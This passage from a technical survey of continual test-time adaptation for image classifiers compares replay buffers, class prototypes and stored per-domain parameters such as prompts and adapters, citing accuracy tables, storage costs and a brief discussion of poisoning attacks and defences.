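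They found the same pattern in small neural networks. One network learned to tell handwritten 0s from 6s and then 1s from 7s. It forgot more when it replayed two old examples than when it replayed none, and replay reduced forgetting only with four or more examples. When the tasks were 0 against 1 and then 6 against 7, replay always helped. The researchers suspect that 0 and 6 look so similar that a couple of examples misrepresent the boundary between them.

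The theorem concerns only particular pairs of tasks, and the harm in the digit experiment ended at four examples. Mahdaviyeh and colleagues note that in an earlier analysis of linear tasks in random directions that share a solution, forgetting falls steadily with each additional example. They also prove that replay does no harm on average if the smallest angle between two tasks is at least 45°, and never does harm if the model would have forgotten nothing without it. They cite work by Chaudhry and colleagues in which even one stored example per class improved performance. The practical risk is greatest for a tiny buffer that covers an old domain unevenly, such as one with 6.4 images for 100 classes.

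### Rehearsing wrong labels

A model that replays past test inputs from a buffer can train on a wrong pseudo-label many times instead of once. RoTTA uses an uncertainty score to remove uncertain predictions, but confident mistakes score well and stay in the buffer. Balancing the buffer by class doesn't help, because horses misclassified as deer fill the places reserved for deer. The same could happen in SloMo-Fast's queues.

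One remedy is to relabel the stored images periodically with the current model, which Alhuwaider and colleagues tested in a version of FPS. For the method that only computes statistics, this raised accuracy from 52.4% to 64.0% with eight places in memory, but lowered it from 76.1% to 69.8% with 32. New labels are better than old ones only if the model has improved since, and a model that is forgetting fog will label its stored fog images less accurately than before. Mixing in labelled source examples is safer, because part of every target is then correct whatever the model predicts.

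### Privacy and storage

AR-TTA and the replay version of RMT require the operator to keep source images, and both papers acknowledge that this may raise privacy problems. Döbler and colleagues offer a version of RMT without replay for cases where it does.

Storing test inputs also raises privacy problems. Yuan and colleagues motivate RoTTA partly by data protection rules that keep source data private, but RoTTA stores images from its users. It discards most of them soon after they arrive. Reservoir sampling is better suited to preserving old domains, but it may keep a photograph from the first day for years.

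Storage is a smaller obstacle. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes up about 150 kilobytes, so RoTTA's 64 images would need about 10 megabytes and AR-TTA's 2,000 about 300 megabytes. The weights of a ResNet-50 take up about 100 megabytes. If 500 images are enough, as in AR-TTA's tests, they would need about 75 megabytes, less than the model, and compression would shrink them considerably. One percent of ImageNet's training set is almost 13,000 images, or about 1.9 gigabytes uncompressed.

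A model that can generate data may not need to store any. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a small language model learned four operations on three-digit numbers one after another, and replaying examples it had generated itself eliminated forgetting. An image classifier cannot generate its own inputs, so the alternatives to storing examples are stored features or synthetic images made separately.

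### Hostile inputs

If a model trains on the images its users send, an attacker can harm it by submitting poisoned images, which contain small, deliberate alterations. The updates they cause make the model worse on other people's images. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (2023) tested four adaptation methods, including Tent, on short streams with poisoned images scattered at random. A low proportion of poisoned images was enough to reduce accuracy significantly.

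Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that earlier studies overstated the danger of poisoned data. Some attacks in those studies required the model's current weights or other users' images, and others submitted all the poisoned data before adaptation began. Su and colleagues assumed that an attacker knows only the source model and the answers to the attacker's own queries. Under these limits, existing attacks did less damage than previously reported, but the team's own attack was more effective and still posed a serious risk.

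They found four features that tend to make a method more robust: ignoring uncertain predictions, training on altered copies of each image, using a slow teacher, and randomly restoring source weights. CoTTA has the last three. Ignoring uncertain predictions works against inputs meant to confuse the model, but not against those that make it confidently wrong.

Other defences protect the normalisation statistics. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) explains that MedBN replaces the batch mean with a median so that a few extreme inputs have less influence. For example, the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a mean of 22 but a median of 3. The paper proposes its own defence, which operators can wrap around an existing adaptation method.

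A replay buffer can prolong the damage from an attack. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026), which concerns a classifier of network traffic, points out that an attacker who corrupts the buffer just once can influence every later update. The paper tests an attacker who can write to the buffer and changes the label of every stored example, which requires far more access than an ordinary user has.

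The storage rule determines how much of a replay buffer an attacker can fill just by sending inputs. If the buffer keeps the newest 64 images, 64 hostile ones fill it, though the next 64 ordinary images clear them out. If a buffer of the same size uses reservoir sampling and has already seen 50,000 inputs, the chance that it stores any of the 64 hostile images is less than 10%, but any it does store could stay for a very long time. A buffer of labelled source examples is immune to this attack because it stores nothing from the stream.

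## Class prototypes as a compact memory

A replay buffer keeps whole inputs, but a method that only needs to know where a class lies among the network's features can store one vector per class instead. This vector, the class prototype, is usually the mean of the features of the class's examples. If $f(x)$ is the feature vector for input $x$ and class $c$ has $N_c$ examples, then

$$P_c = \frac{1}{N_c} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{class } c} f(x_i)$$

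A ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features per image. At four bytes per feature, prototypes for ImageNet's 1,000 classes therefore take about 8 megabytes. The same space would hold about 54 uncompressed colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or one for every 19 classes. A mean also reveals less about any one person than a stored photograph does, but it does not record how much the examples of a class vary.

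### Classifying, training and measuring drift

The simplest use of prototypes is to classify with them. The network computes the features $z$ of an input and picks the class whose prototype points in the most similar direction:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\min_c \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 - \cos(z, P_c)\big)$$

T3A (2021) freezes the feature extractor and builds a prototype classifier from test inputs as they arrive. Its results vary. In *Mitigating the Bias in the Model for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Chung, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), T3A classified 53.4% of CIFAR100-C images correctly, compared with 55.1% for the frozen source model. *TestDG* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested a different network on CIFAR10-C corruptions it had not adapted to, and T3A reduced the error from 25.3% to 13.6%.

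Most methods keep the ordinary classifier and use the prototypes in training. A contrastive loss pulls the features of a test image towards the prototype of its pseudo-label $\hat{y}$ and away from the others:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z, P_{\hat{y}})/\tau\big)}{\sum_c \exp\big(\cos(z, P_c)/\tau\big)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how far the cosine with the right prototype must exceed the others for the loss to be small. Suppose there are two classes, and an image has a cosine of 0.8 with the right prototype and 0.6 with the other. With $\tau = 1$, the fraction is 0.55 and the loss is 0.60, so the pull is strong. With $\tau = 0.1$, a common choice, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is only 0.13. Training then concentrates on images that lie almost equally close to two prototypes.

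The version of the loss in DMSE and SloMo-Fast also pushes each image away from the rest of the batch, including other images of the same class. A batch of 200 CIFAR-10 images would have about 20 from each class, so the loss partly counteracts the clustering it is meant to produce.

A squared-error loss is simpler:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sq}} = \| z - P_{\hat{y}} \|^2$$

It constrains both the length and the direction of the feature vector, and it has no term that pushes classes apart. Both losses pull the feature toward the wrong class when the pseudo-label is wrong.

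Prototypes can also show how far a network has drifted. PeTTA, described earlier, compares running class means with source means and slows its teacher as they separate. Chung and colleagues measured drift using the true labels, which the adapting model does not see, to compute the mean of each class's features. In every domain, these means were further from the source prototypes under EATA alone than when the researchers added their prototype losses. The spread within classes also grew along the stream under EATA alone and stayed lower with the added losses. Both results are partly due to the design of the losses, which pull features towards prototypes, so accuracy is the better test.

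### Prototypes from source data

An operator who has labelled source images can use the source model to compute prototypes from them before release, so the images don't have to be shipped with the model. RMT, one of the slow-teacher methods, does this. Chung and colleagues use up to 100,000 training images, about 100 for each ImageNet class. They add two losses to an existing adaptation method. A squared-error loss pulls features towards the fixed source prototypes, and a contrastive loss pulls them towards a second set that is updated from the test data. Both losses apply only to images on which the network is fairly confident.

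The table shows results on ImageNet-C, with clean images as a sixteenth and final domain.

| Accuracy (%) | Mean of 16 domains | Clean images at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Source model, frozen | 21.7 | 76.1 |
| Tent | 32.6 | 49.9 |
| Tent with prototypes | 44.2 | 62.8 |
| EATA | 49.8 | 73.8 |
| EATA with prototypes | 51.3 | 74.2 |
| CoTTA | 37.4 | 74.0 |
| CoTTA with prototypes | 46.9 | 73.2 |
| RMT | 41.7 | 66.6 |
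| RMT with prototypes | 42.8 | 65.1 |

By the end, Tent's accuracy on clean images had fallen by 26 points, and adding prototypes halved that drop. When the corruptions came in random order, prototypes raised Tent's average accuracy from 14.5% to 44.6%. They also improved the average for CoTTA and RMT, but slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. The networks kept adapting during the clean test, so the clean-image scores reflect both what they retained and what they relearned.

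Using source prototypes doesn't guarantee that a model will retain what it learned. SANTA and RMT both use them, but in Roy and colleagues' stricter test, with adaptation switched off, SANTA kept its accuracy on clean images and RMT did not.

Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Subspace*, compute prototypes from all the source images and then freeze the feature extractor. Their method, GOLD, adapts a small module placed after it. The classifier computes its scores as $Wz$, where each row of $W$ belongs to one class. Moving $z$ at right angles to every row changes no score, so the smallest change in the features that produces a desired change in the scores lies in the space the rows span. GOLD works with 64 directions, the columns of a matrix $V$, and learns one scale for each:

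$$z' = z + V\big(S \odot (V^\top z)\big)$$

When all 64 numbers in $S$ are zero, the features are the same as the source model's. $S$ is trained with a teacher's labels and a contrastive loss against the fixed prototypes.

GOLD re-estimates the directions as new images arrive. It starts from $W^\top W$ and averages in the outer product $g g^\top$ for each confident image, where $g$ is the gradient of the highest class score with respect to the features. Because the classifier is linear, $g$ is the row of $W$ for the predicted class. The update, which Lai and colleagues intend to bring in information about the new domain, therefore reflects only which classes the network predicts confidently. That may be why the estimated directions matched those from the source classifier almost exactly, with a similarity above 0.98.

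### Prototypes from the classifier's last layer

The rows of a released model's last layer are already close to a set of class prototypes. The score for class $c$ is the dot product of the features with row $w_c$, so training turns the features of that class towards $w_c$. Roy and colleagues use these rows as the starting prototypes in DMSE, which needs no source data. They also ran three methods with both kinds of prototype.

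| Error (%) | ImageNet-C, shorter | ImageNet-C, longer | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMT, source means | 60.2 | 69.9 | 17.3 | 30.4 |
| RMT, classifier rows | 59.8 | 69.9 | 16.7 | 30.6 |
| SANTA, source means | 60.1 | 60.3 | 16.1 | 30.3 |
| SANTA, classifier rows | 60.5 | 60.3 | 16.5 | 30.5 |
| DMSE, source means | 58.0 | 57.6 | 16.1 | 30.1 |
| DMSE, classifier rows | 58.1 | 57.5 | 16.4 | 30.4 |

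No difference exceeds 0.6 points, and the rows are sometimes better, so an operator without source images loses very little when adapting to corruptions. However, the rows share a direction with the class means but not necessarily a length, so they suit cosine-based losses but not the squared-error loss. Chung and colleagues start their moving prototypes from the same rows and scale rows and features to length one. Without this scaling, their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 51.0%.

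### SloMo-Fast's queue of test features

Prototypes can also come from the stream itself, which is the only way for them to contain anything about fog. The difficulty is choosing which images to trust. In SloMo-Fast, the fast teacher labels each image, and Iftee and colleagues keep a queue of up to ten feature vectors per class. The queue works as follows:

1. The entropy of the fast teacher's prediction must be at most 0.5.
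2. The method alters the image by shuffling its pixels or patches or by covering its centre, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls. The fall must be at least 0.2.
3. If the queue for that class has room, the features go in. If it is full, they replace the entry with the highest entropy, provided their own is lower.
4. At fixed intervals, the method removes the entry with the lowest entropy from every queue.
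5. The prototype is the mean of the entries, each weighted by $1/H$, where $H$ is its entropy.

Iftee and colleagues write that the second step keeps predictions that stay stable when the image changes slightly, but their formula and algorithm keep those that don't. The formula makes more sense, even though it seems counterintuitive, because the test comes from DeYO, a 2024 method whose alterations are meant to destroy the object. If a network still confidently predicts "deer" after the deer has been scrambled, it was probably relying on the grass behind it.

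The fourth step removes entries so that the queue can keep accepting new features. A full queue accepts only features with lower entropy than its highest-entropy entry, so without removals the entropy threshold would keep falling until almost nothing could enter.

The weighting gives confident mistakes a lot of influence. Suppose nine entries are correct and have an entropy of 0.4, and one is wrong and has an entropy of 0.05. The wrong entry has a weight of 20, and the other nine have 2.5 each, or 22.5 together. The wrong entry then makes up 47% of the prototype, at least until the next removal.

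Iftee and colleagues varied the size of the queue:

| Error (%) by places per class | 5 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 15.0 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 14.9 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR100-C | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| ImageNet-C | 54.5 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 59.9 | 63.7 |

Queue size made no difference on the CIFAR sets, but on ImageNet-C, increasing it from 20 to 100 raised the error from 53.1% to 63.7%. Wrong labels are one possible reason. A short queue keeps only the most confident features, while a long one takes nearly everything that passes the tests, and the model misclassifies more than half of the images on ImageNet-C. The age of the features is another possible reason, but it may matter less. ImageNet-C has at most 50 images per class for each corruption, so a queue of 100 must span several corruptions and holds features from much earlier versions of the network. But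 a queue of 100 did no harm on CIFAR100-C, which has only 100 images per class for each corruption.

A queue also takes much more memory than a single mean. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, queues with ten places per class take about 82 megabytes, nearly as much as the weights of a ResNet-50. Queues with 100 places per class take about 820 megabytes.

### When the features move away

A stored prototype reflects the network as it was when the prototype was computed, so it can become misleading if the network later changes, even if the network has forgotten nothing.

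Suppose a network has two features and two classes, with prototypes at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and all inputs of a class have the same features. If adapting to fog rotates the features by 50 degrees, inputs of the first class move to (0.64, 0.77). Their cosine similarity is 0.64 with their own prototype and 0.77 with the other, so they are nearer to the wrong one. Inputs of the second class move to (−0.77, 0.64) and stay nearest to their own prototype. The old prototypes therefore assign every input to the second class, even though the two classes are still at right angles and a new classifier could separate them perfectly. A loss that pulls each input towards its nearest prototype would then merge the classes.

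The same thing happens in a network with a frozen classification layer, as in Tent and EATA, because the rows of that layer are also fixed directions. In such a network, fixed prototypes can usefully keep the features aligned with those rows, as long as the rotation is still small and the pseudo-labels are mostly right. If the classifier trains along with the features, the network can tolerate the rotation, and fixed prototypes are only a hindrance.

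A prototype that follows the data avoids this problem if the rotation is gradual, but it also absorbs mislabelled inputs. In the unrotated example, if 20% of the inputs labelled as the first class really belong to the second, the prototype settles at

$$0.8 \times (1, 0) + 0.2 \times (0, 1) = (0.8,\ 0.2)$$

The prototype now points 14 degrees away from the true class. If the other prototype is still correct, the boundary between them moves from 45 to 52 degrees. Inputs of the second class that fall between those angles then get the wrong label and pull the prototype further away. Hoang and colleagues' two-cluster classifier, which stored class means as moving prototypes, collapsed through this kind of feedback.

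SloMo-Fast also fills its queues with features from the fast teacher but uses them in losses that pull the features of the slow teacher, which trains separately. The two networks start as identical copies, but their feature spaces may later rotate relative to each other, and nothing in the queue corrects for this mismatch.

### Fixed or moving prototypes

Chung and colleagues tested fixed and moving prototypes on top of EATA, which alone averaged 49.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C. Moving prototypes raised this to 50.6%, fixed ones to 50.8%, and both together to 51.3%. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, which suggests that the two types help in different ways.

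The moving prototypes in this experiment changed very slowly. Each update keeps 99.6% of the old value, so the original value's share halves after 173 updates. A class's prototype can update only when an image of that class arrives, which happens in about one batch in 16 with 1,000 classes and batches of 64. Halving therefore takes about 180,000 images, more than three corruptions of the full ImageNet-C, and even more because the method skips uncertain images. Faster updates did worse, though every speed the researchers tried improved on plain EATA. The moving prototypes became more similar to the true class means over the stream, so mislabelled images had not pulled them away from those means.

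DMSE, a method from Roy and colleagues, gives each test image the label of its nearest prototype. It accepts the image if the distance is below 0.3, which corresponds to an angle of about 66 degrees, and averages the accepted features into a new prototype. The distance can be measured to either the original classifier rows or the latest prototypes. On ImageNet-C, using the original rows gave an error of 58.1%, and using the latest prototypes gave 59.1%. The prototypes moved in both cases, so this difference does not show that fixed prototypes are better. Keeping them fixed gave an error of 58.5%, slightly higher than moving them while measuring distance to the original rows. On CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C, fixed and moving prototypes were within 0.1 points of each other.

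Differences this small may be chance. In another experiment, Roy and colleagues varied the weight and temperature of the contrastive loss. A weight of zero removes the loss, so the temperature can't have any effect, yet three runs with different temperatures had errors of 61.0%, 59.3% and 59.6%. If runs that should be the same differ by this much, a gap of 0.4 or even 1.0 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

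DMSE's moving prototypes also have almost no memory, because each new one is the average of the accepted features in the current batch and keeps no share of the old value. On ImageNet-C, a batch of 64 usually contains at most one image of a class, so the average is typically the features of a single recent image. Mistakes cannot build up when the original rows decide which features are accepted, but the prototypes also cannot accumulate information about a domain such as fog.

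### Prototypes of a domain in TestDG

Lee and colleagues store prototypes of domains, not of classes. TestDG aims for features that look the same in every domain, on the reasoning that such features should also work in domains the model has yet to meet. It alternates between two steps. In the first, a small extra network learns to compress the features of an image into four numbers that distinguish the current domain from the previous one. In the second, the main network trains to remove that distinction, by bringing the four numbers $e_i$ for each current image close to a stored set $p_i$ from the previous domain:

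$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \| e_i - p_i \|_1$$

A sudden change in the network's average confidence marks a new domain. On CIFAR10-C, TestDG then picks 40 of the last 256 stored vectors as prototypes, choosing a set whose distribution is as close as possible to that of all 256. This selection gave an error of 7.7%, compared with 8.4% for reservoir sampling and 8.8% for the newest vectors. (These experiments used a vision transformer, whose error without adaptation was 28.2%, so the figures don't compare directly with those for other methods.)

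The prototypes go out of date as the network trains. TestDG therefore adjusts them at every step so that their overall distance from the current images' vectors is the same before and after the update. To check the adjustment, Lee and colleagues computed the correct prototypes by passing the original images through the updated network. The adjusted prototypes were closer to these than the unadjusted ones were, and the adjustment lowered the error from 8.0% to 7.7%.

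Keeping more of the past made the method worse:

| Previous domains kept | Error during adaptation (%) | Error on corruptions never seen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 12.7 |
| 5 | 8.2 | 13.1 |

Lee and colleagues attribute this to staleness, since the network has been updated the most times since the oldest prototypes were computed. That is plausible, but the loss could also be the cause. It pairs current images with stored prototypes at random, so with five domains stored it pulls the features towards five different targets at once. Recomputing the old prototypes from saved images would separate the two explanations, because if the error stayed high, staleness could not be the cause.

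On the driving images, TestDG scored 71.9, 73.2 and 72.8 in fog over three rounds of weather, compared with 69.1 for the frozen model. It keeps a single prototype for the previous domain. It also resets each weight to its source value with a probability of 10% at each step, so about half of them are reset at least once within seven steps. The steady scores therefore probably come more from quick readaptation than from memory.

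### Prototypes stored as images

Staleness disappears if the current network recomputes the prototypes, but that requires images to compute them from. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation*, make a small set of synthetic images for this purpose before release. Their method, DIPTTA, starts from random images $s$ with class labels and improves them in two nested loops:

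1. A copy of the source model trains briefly on the synthetic images, which changes its weights from $\theta$ to $\theta^*(s)$.
2. The method measures the copy's loss on real source images and changes the pixels of the synthetic images to lower that loss:

$$s \leftarrow s - \beta\, \nabla_s \mathcal{L}_{\text{source}}\big(\theta^*(s)\big)$$

The synthetic images form a condensed training set. At every step of the stream, DIPTTA passes them through the current student and averages their features by class to get the prototypes. If adapting to fog rotated all features by 50 degrees, the synthetic images' features would rotate too, so the prototypes would still match their classes. Mislabelled test images can't contaminate the prototypes, because the synthetic images' labels come from the source data.

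Refreshed prototypes follow all changes in the network, including harmful ones, so if two classes began to merge, their prototypes would merge too. DIPTTA guards against this with a replay loss that trains the classifier to assign each refreshed prototype to its correct class. This closely resembles replaying labelled source images.

The ablation separates refreshing from a second component, which weights test images by how certain the prediction is. This component averages the predictions of several slightly different classifiers that all fit the source prototypes, instead of relying on one classifier's entropy.

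| Error (%) | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes computed once, entropy only (RMT) | 16.7 | 30.4 | 60.2 |
| Refreshed prototypes, entropy only | 14.5 | 28.7 | 59.6 |
| Prototypes computed once, averaged classifiers | 15.2 | 28.1 | 59.0 |
| Refreshed prototypes, averaged classifiers | 13.9 | 27.8 | 58.4 |

The last two rows give the cleaner comparison, because RMT also differs from DIPTTA in other ways. Refreshing lowered the error by 1.3 points on CIFAR10-C, 0.3 on CIFAR100-C and 0.6 on ImageNet-C. Staleness therefore reduces accuracy, but only slightly on streams of this length. These are online errors, which don't directly measure retention.

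On the longer CCC streams, DIPTTA reached 51.2% accuracy on the easy level and 40.7% on the medium level, about two points above RDumb on each. But accurate prototypes of clean images are not enough when the network recognises hardly anything in the stream. On CCC-Hard, DIPTTA reached only 9.4%, slightly below RDumb and less than half the accuracy of ROID with ASR's resets.

Storing one uncompressed synthetic image for each ImageNet class takes about 150 megabytes, compared with 8 for the prototypes. The images should also take time to process, although Wang and colleagues report only 4% more time than RMT on ImageNet-C, with batches of 200. That is surprisingly little if 1,000 or more synthetic images pass through the network with every batch.

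### One vector for several kinds of weather

Prototypes computed from test inputs contain some information about fog, unlike source means, classifier rows and distilled images, but they average it with information from other conditions. Suppose pedestrians in clear weather have the features (1, 0) and pedestrians in fog have (0.6, 0.8). If both are equally common, the prototype is (0.8, 0.4), which is about 27 degrees from either group and may not match the features of any real image. Training towards it encourages the network to represent pedestrians the same way in all weather, which can help in every domain, but the prototype doesn't contain the information needed to handle fog in particular. SloMo-Fast's queue might hold separate vectors from fog and from night, but the method uses only their weighted mean and doesn't record which domain each came from.

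## Storing separate parameters for each domain

A network with a single set of weights, like a single prototype per class, has to work for every kind of weather. The alternative is to freeze most of the network, keep a small set of extra parameters for each domain, and load the matching set when a domain returns. Training at night then changes only the night parameters. Recognising the domain is difficult, however, because an unlabelled stream has no domain labels.

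The extra parameters can be the scales and shifts of the normalisation layers, but prompts and low-rank adapters are also common. A prompt is a handful of trainable vectors that a vision transformer processes alongside the vectors for an image's patches. A low-rank adapter is a pair of thin trainable matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix.

### One prompt per labelled domain

The simplest version requires labelled data and a trainer who knows where each domain begins. *S-Prompts Learning with Pre-trained Transformers* (Wang, Huang and Hong, 2022) freezes a pretrained transformer and trains a new prompt and classifier for each domain. It also runs each domain's training images through the frozen network without a prompt, groups the features into five clusters and stores the centres. A test image gets the prompt of the domain with the centre nearest to its features.

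When trained to detect fake images from five sources in turn, the method reached an average accuracy of 74.5%, compared with 61.3% for L2P, which shares a pool of prompts between domains. Both used the same vision transformer and stored no examples. A version of the method built on CLIP, a pair of networks trained to match images with text, reached 88.7%.

Training never changes an old domain's parameters here, so any forgetting must come from loading the wrong ones. In the CLIP version, average forgetting was 0.7 points, and accuracy on images from the generator BigGAN fell from 98.9% to 96.8% as three more domains arrived. When Wang and colleagues supplied each image's domain, average accuracy rose four points to 92.7%, mostly because accuracy on the last domain rose from 68.9% to 85.6%. The forgetting measure leaves out the last domain, so it does not reflect most of the accuracy lost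 to wrong choices.

The method identified the right domain only about 80% of the time, but choosing prompts at random still gave 80.1% accuracy. A wrong prompt often works well enough when the domains share a task.

### DPCore: matching batches by their statistics

DPCore does without labels and domain boundaries. Before the stream begins, Zhang and colleagues run 300 unlabelled source images through the source model and record the mean and standard deviation of each feature. Each entry in the store then consists of a prompt $p^j$ and the feature statistics $\mu^j$ and $\sigma^j$ of the batches it came from. A new batch goes through these steps:

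1. The frozen model processes the batch without a prompt, and DPCore computes the feature mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$.
2. It measures the distance to every stored entry and turns the distances into weights, where $\tau$ sets how strongly the nearest entries dominate:

$$d_j = \|\mu_t - \mu^j\| + \|\sigma_t - \sigma^j\|, \qquad w^j = \frac{e^{-d_j/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{-d_l/\tau}}$$

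3. It mixes the stored prompts in these proportions and runs the batch again with the mixture. With $\tau = 1$ and two entries at distances 1 and 3, the mixture is 88% of the first prompt and 12% of the second.
4. It checks whether the mixture has brought the batch's statistics closer to those of the source images. The distance must fall to about 80% of its value without a prompt.
5. If it does, DPCore takes one gradient step on the mixture to get the final prompt $p_t$, and moves every stored prompt towards it:

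$$p^j \leftarrow p^j + \alpha\, w^j (p_t - p^j)$$

The stored statistics move towards those of the batch in the same way.

6. If it doesn't, DPCore treats the domain as new. It trains a prompt from a random start to bring the batch's statistics close to the source's, and stores it as a new entry.

Mixing makes sense because prompts transfer well between similar domains and badly between different ones. A prompt trained on Gaussian noise gave an error of 40.4% on shot noise, compared with 39.9% for a prompt trained on shot noise. On reduced contrast, the Gaussian prompt raised the error from 91.4% to 95.7%. DPCore created 14 entries for the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, with one entry shared by all three kinds of noise and two used for changed brightness.

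The error was 50.8% with one prompt for the whole stream, 48.3% with a new prompt for every batch, and 39.9% with the complete method. Training a new prompt for every batch also took six times as long as the complete method. Much of the benefit therefore comes from training each prompt on many batches of similar images, as well as from keeping different domains separate.

### ReservoirTTA: several adapted models

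*ReservoirTTA* (Vray, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) extends an existing adaptation method by keeping up to 16 versions of the trainable parameters. To recognise a domain, it measures how much each channel varies across the batch in the early layers of VGG-19, a separate frozen network. These values describe texture and contrast more than content.

If this style vector is farther than a set threshold from every existing cluster, ReservoirTTA starts a new cluster and a new model. It sets the threshold using the distances between style vectors of source images. The new model begins as a copy of whichever stored model gives the most confident and varied predictions on the batch. Each batch then trains only the model for the nearest cluster. Predictions come from a weighted average of all the models' parameters. In practice, one model nearly always dominates this average when domains change abruptly.

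The table shows errors when the 15 corruptions repeat 20 times.

| Error (%) | CIFAR100-C, first visit | CIFAR100-C, 20th visit | ImageNet-C, first visit | ImageNet-C, 20th visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 61.4 | 99.0 | 62.6 | 99.5 |
| Tent with ReservoirTTA | 38.1 | 44.0 | 62.6 | 58.2 |
| EATA | 30.5 | 30.5 | 57.5 | 55.9 |
| EATA with ReservoirTTA | 30.6 | 28.4 | 58.0 | 51.0 |
| ROID | 29.5 | 29.3 | 56.1 | 55.5 |
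| ROID with ReservoirTTA | 29.6 | 27.8 | 56.4 | 52.1 |

EATA and ROID stay close to the source weights, so they improve little from one visit to the next. With separate parameters for each domain, they start at the same level and keep improving.

Comparing stored parameters with resets is a better test than these online errors of whether the parameters hold knowledge of their domains. On the 20th visit of CIFAR100-C, the error was 32.2% with resets at fixed intervals, 31.2% with resets at each change of domain, and 28.4% when ReservoirTTA with EATA loaded the stored model. Part of the last gain may come from EATA's penalty. With ETA, which has no penalty and is the basis of the fixed-interval resets, ReservoirTTA had an error of 30.0%, still about a point lower than resetting at each change of domain.

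Tent's error rises both because domains interfere with each other and because the model trains on its own wrong labels. ReservoirTTA prevents the interference by giving each domain its own parameters, but Tent's error on CIFAR100-C still rose from 38.1% to 44.0%. A fog model, for example, can still train itself on wrong fog labels. The number of updates doesn't fully explain Tent's original collapse, because even more training did less harm when it stayed within one domain. Each separate model had taken roughly 1,000 steps after 20 visits, while the single model's error already averaged 61.4% during its first pass of 750 steps.

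The same pattern appeared on the driving images, where Tent's night score fell over ten rounds from 40.2 to 34.1 on its own, but only to 38.5 with ReservoirTTA.

### IMSE: storing the strengths of existing features

Baek, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *IMSE*, add no new components to the network. They use singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, each with its own strength:

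$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

The method trains only the strengths $\sigma_i$ and leaves the directions $u_i$ and $v_i$ unchanged. The retrieval variant saves the strengths for each domain. To describe the domain's inputs, it also saves the mean and variance of each channel just after the network turns the image patches into vectors.

IMSE keeps a running average of this description during the stream. When a new input differs from the average by more than a threshold, the method saves the current strengths, finds the stored domain most similar to the new input and loads that domain's strengths as a starting point for further training. The first stored entry is the source model, so training on an unfamiliar domain can always start from it.

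Baek and colleagues report gains of 3.4 percentage points on the standard ImageNet-C stream and 2.4 on one where severity rises and falls gradually. These gains are for the whole method, including a loss that keeps the model's features varied. The standard stream visits each corruption only once, so retrieval can help there only by loading parameters learned on a similar corruption.

### How much 100 domains cost

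Another method, PACE, which *Subspace Optimization for Backpropagation-Free Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes, stores one vector of 2,304 numbers per domain. DPCore's usual prompt has eight vectors of 768 numbers, and the statistics add another 1,536. For a low-rank adapter, suppose it has rank 8 and modifies two 768-by-768 matrices in each of a transformer's 12 layers. Each matrix then needs $2 \times 768 \times 8 = 12{,}288$ numbers. At four bytes per number, the costs are:

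| Stored for each domain | Numbers | One domain | 100 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE vector | 2,304 | 9 KB | 0.9 MB |
| DPCore prompt and statistics | 7,680 | 31 KB | 3.1 MB |
| Normalisation weights of a ResNet-50 | 53,000 | 212 KB | 21 MB |
| Low-rank adapter | 294,912 | 1.2 MB | 118 MB |
| Complete vision transformer (ViT-Base) | 86.6 million | 346 MB | 35 GB |

Only the complete copies are impractical. The CLIP version of S-Prompts adds 0.03% to the model per domain, or 3% after 100.

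The number of entries need not match the number of domains. DPCore sets no limit on entries, and its store grew from 14 to 25 when the same corruptions arrived in an irregular order. Vray and colleagues tested DPCore on 15 corruptions and reported a share of trainable parameters that implies about 150 prompts. IMSE, as Baek and colleagues describe it, saves an entry at every detected change and has no rule for merging entries, so a domain that returns 20 times could produce 20 entries. PACE removes the most redundant vectors. ReservoirTTA stops at 16 models, although Iftee and colleagues criticise it for growing without bound.

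### How old knowledge still gets lost

S-Prompts never changes old parameters, but DPCore moves every stored prompt a little with each matched batch, so it gradually overwrites them. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the fog prompt has a weight of 0.05 whenever a night batch arrives. Each night batch then moves the fog prompt 0.5% of the way towards the prompt in use at night. If night lasted as long as an ImageNet-C corruption, which is 79 batches, the fog prompt would move about a third of the way.

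Vray and colleagues found evidence of such a decline over long streams. On ImageNet-C, DPCore's error rose from 40.2% on the first visit to 46.0% on the twentieth. When they stored the same kind of prompt in ReservoirTTA, which also used a different training loss, the error fell from 38.0% to 33.7%. Wrong pseudo-labels can't have caused DPCore's decline, because it trains on feature statistics instead. The cause could be gradual overwriting or the mixing of about 150 prompts, many of them presumably near-duplicates. In Zhang and colleagues' own test on driving images, DPCore's score rose slightly over three rounds in a regular order (62.1 to 62.8) and fell slightly in an irregular one (61.4 to 60.7).

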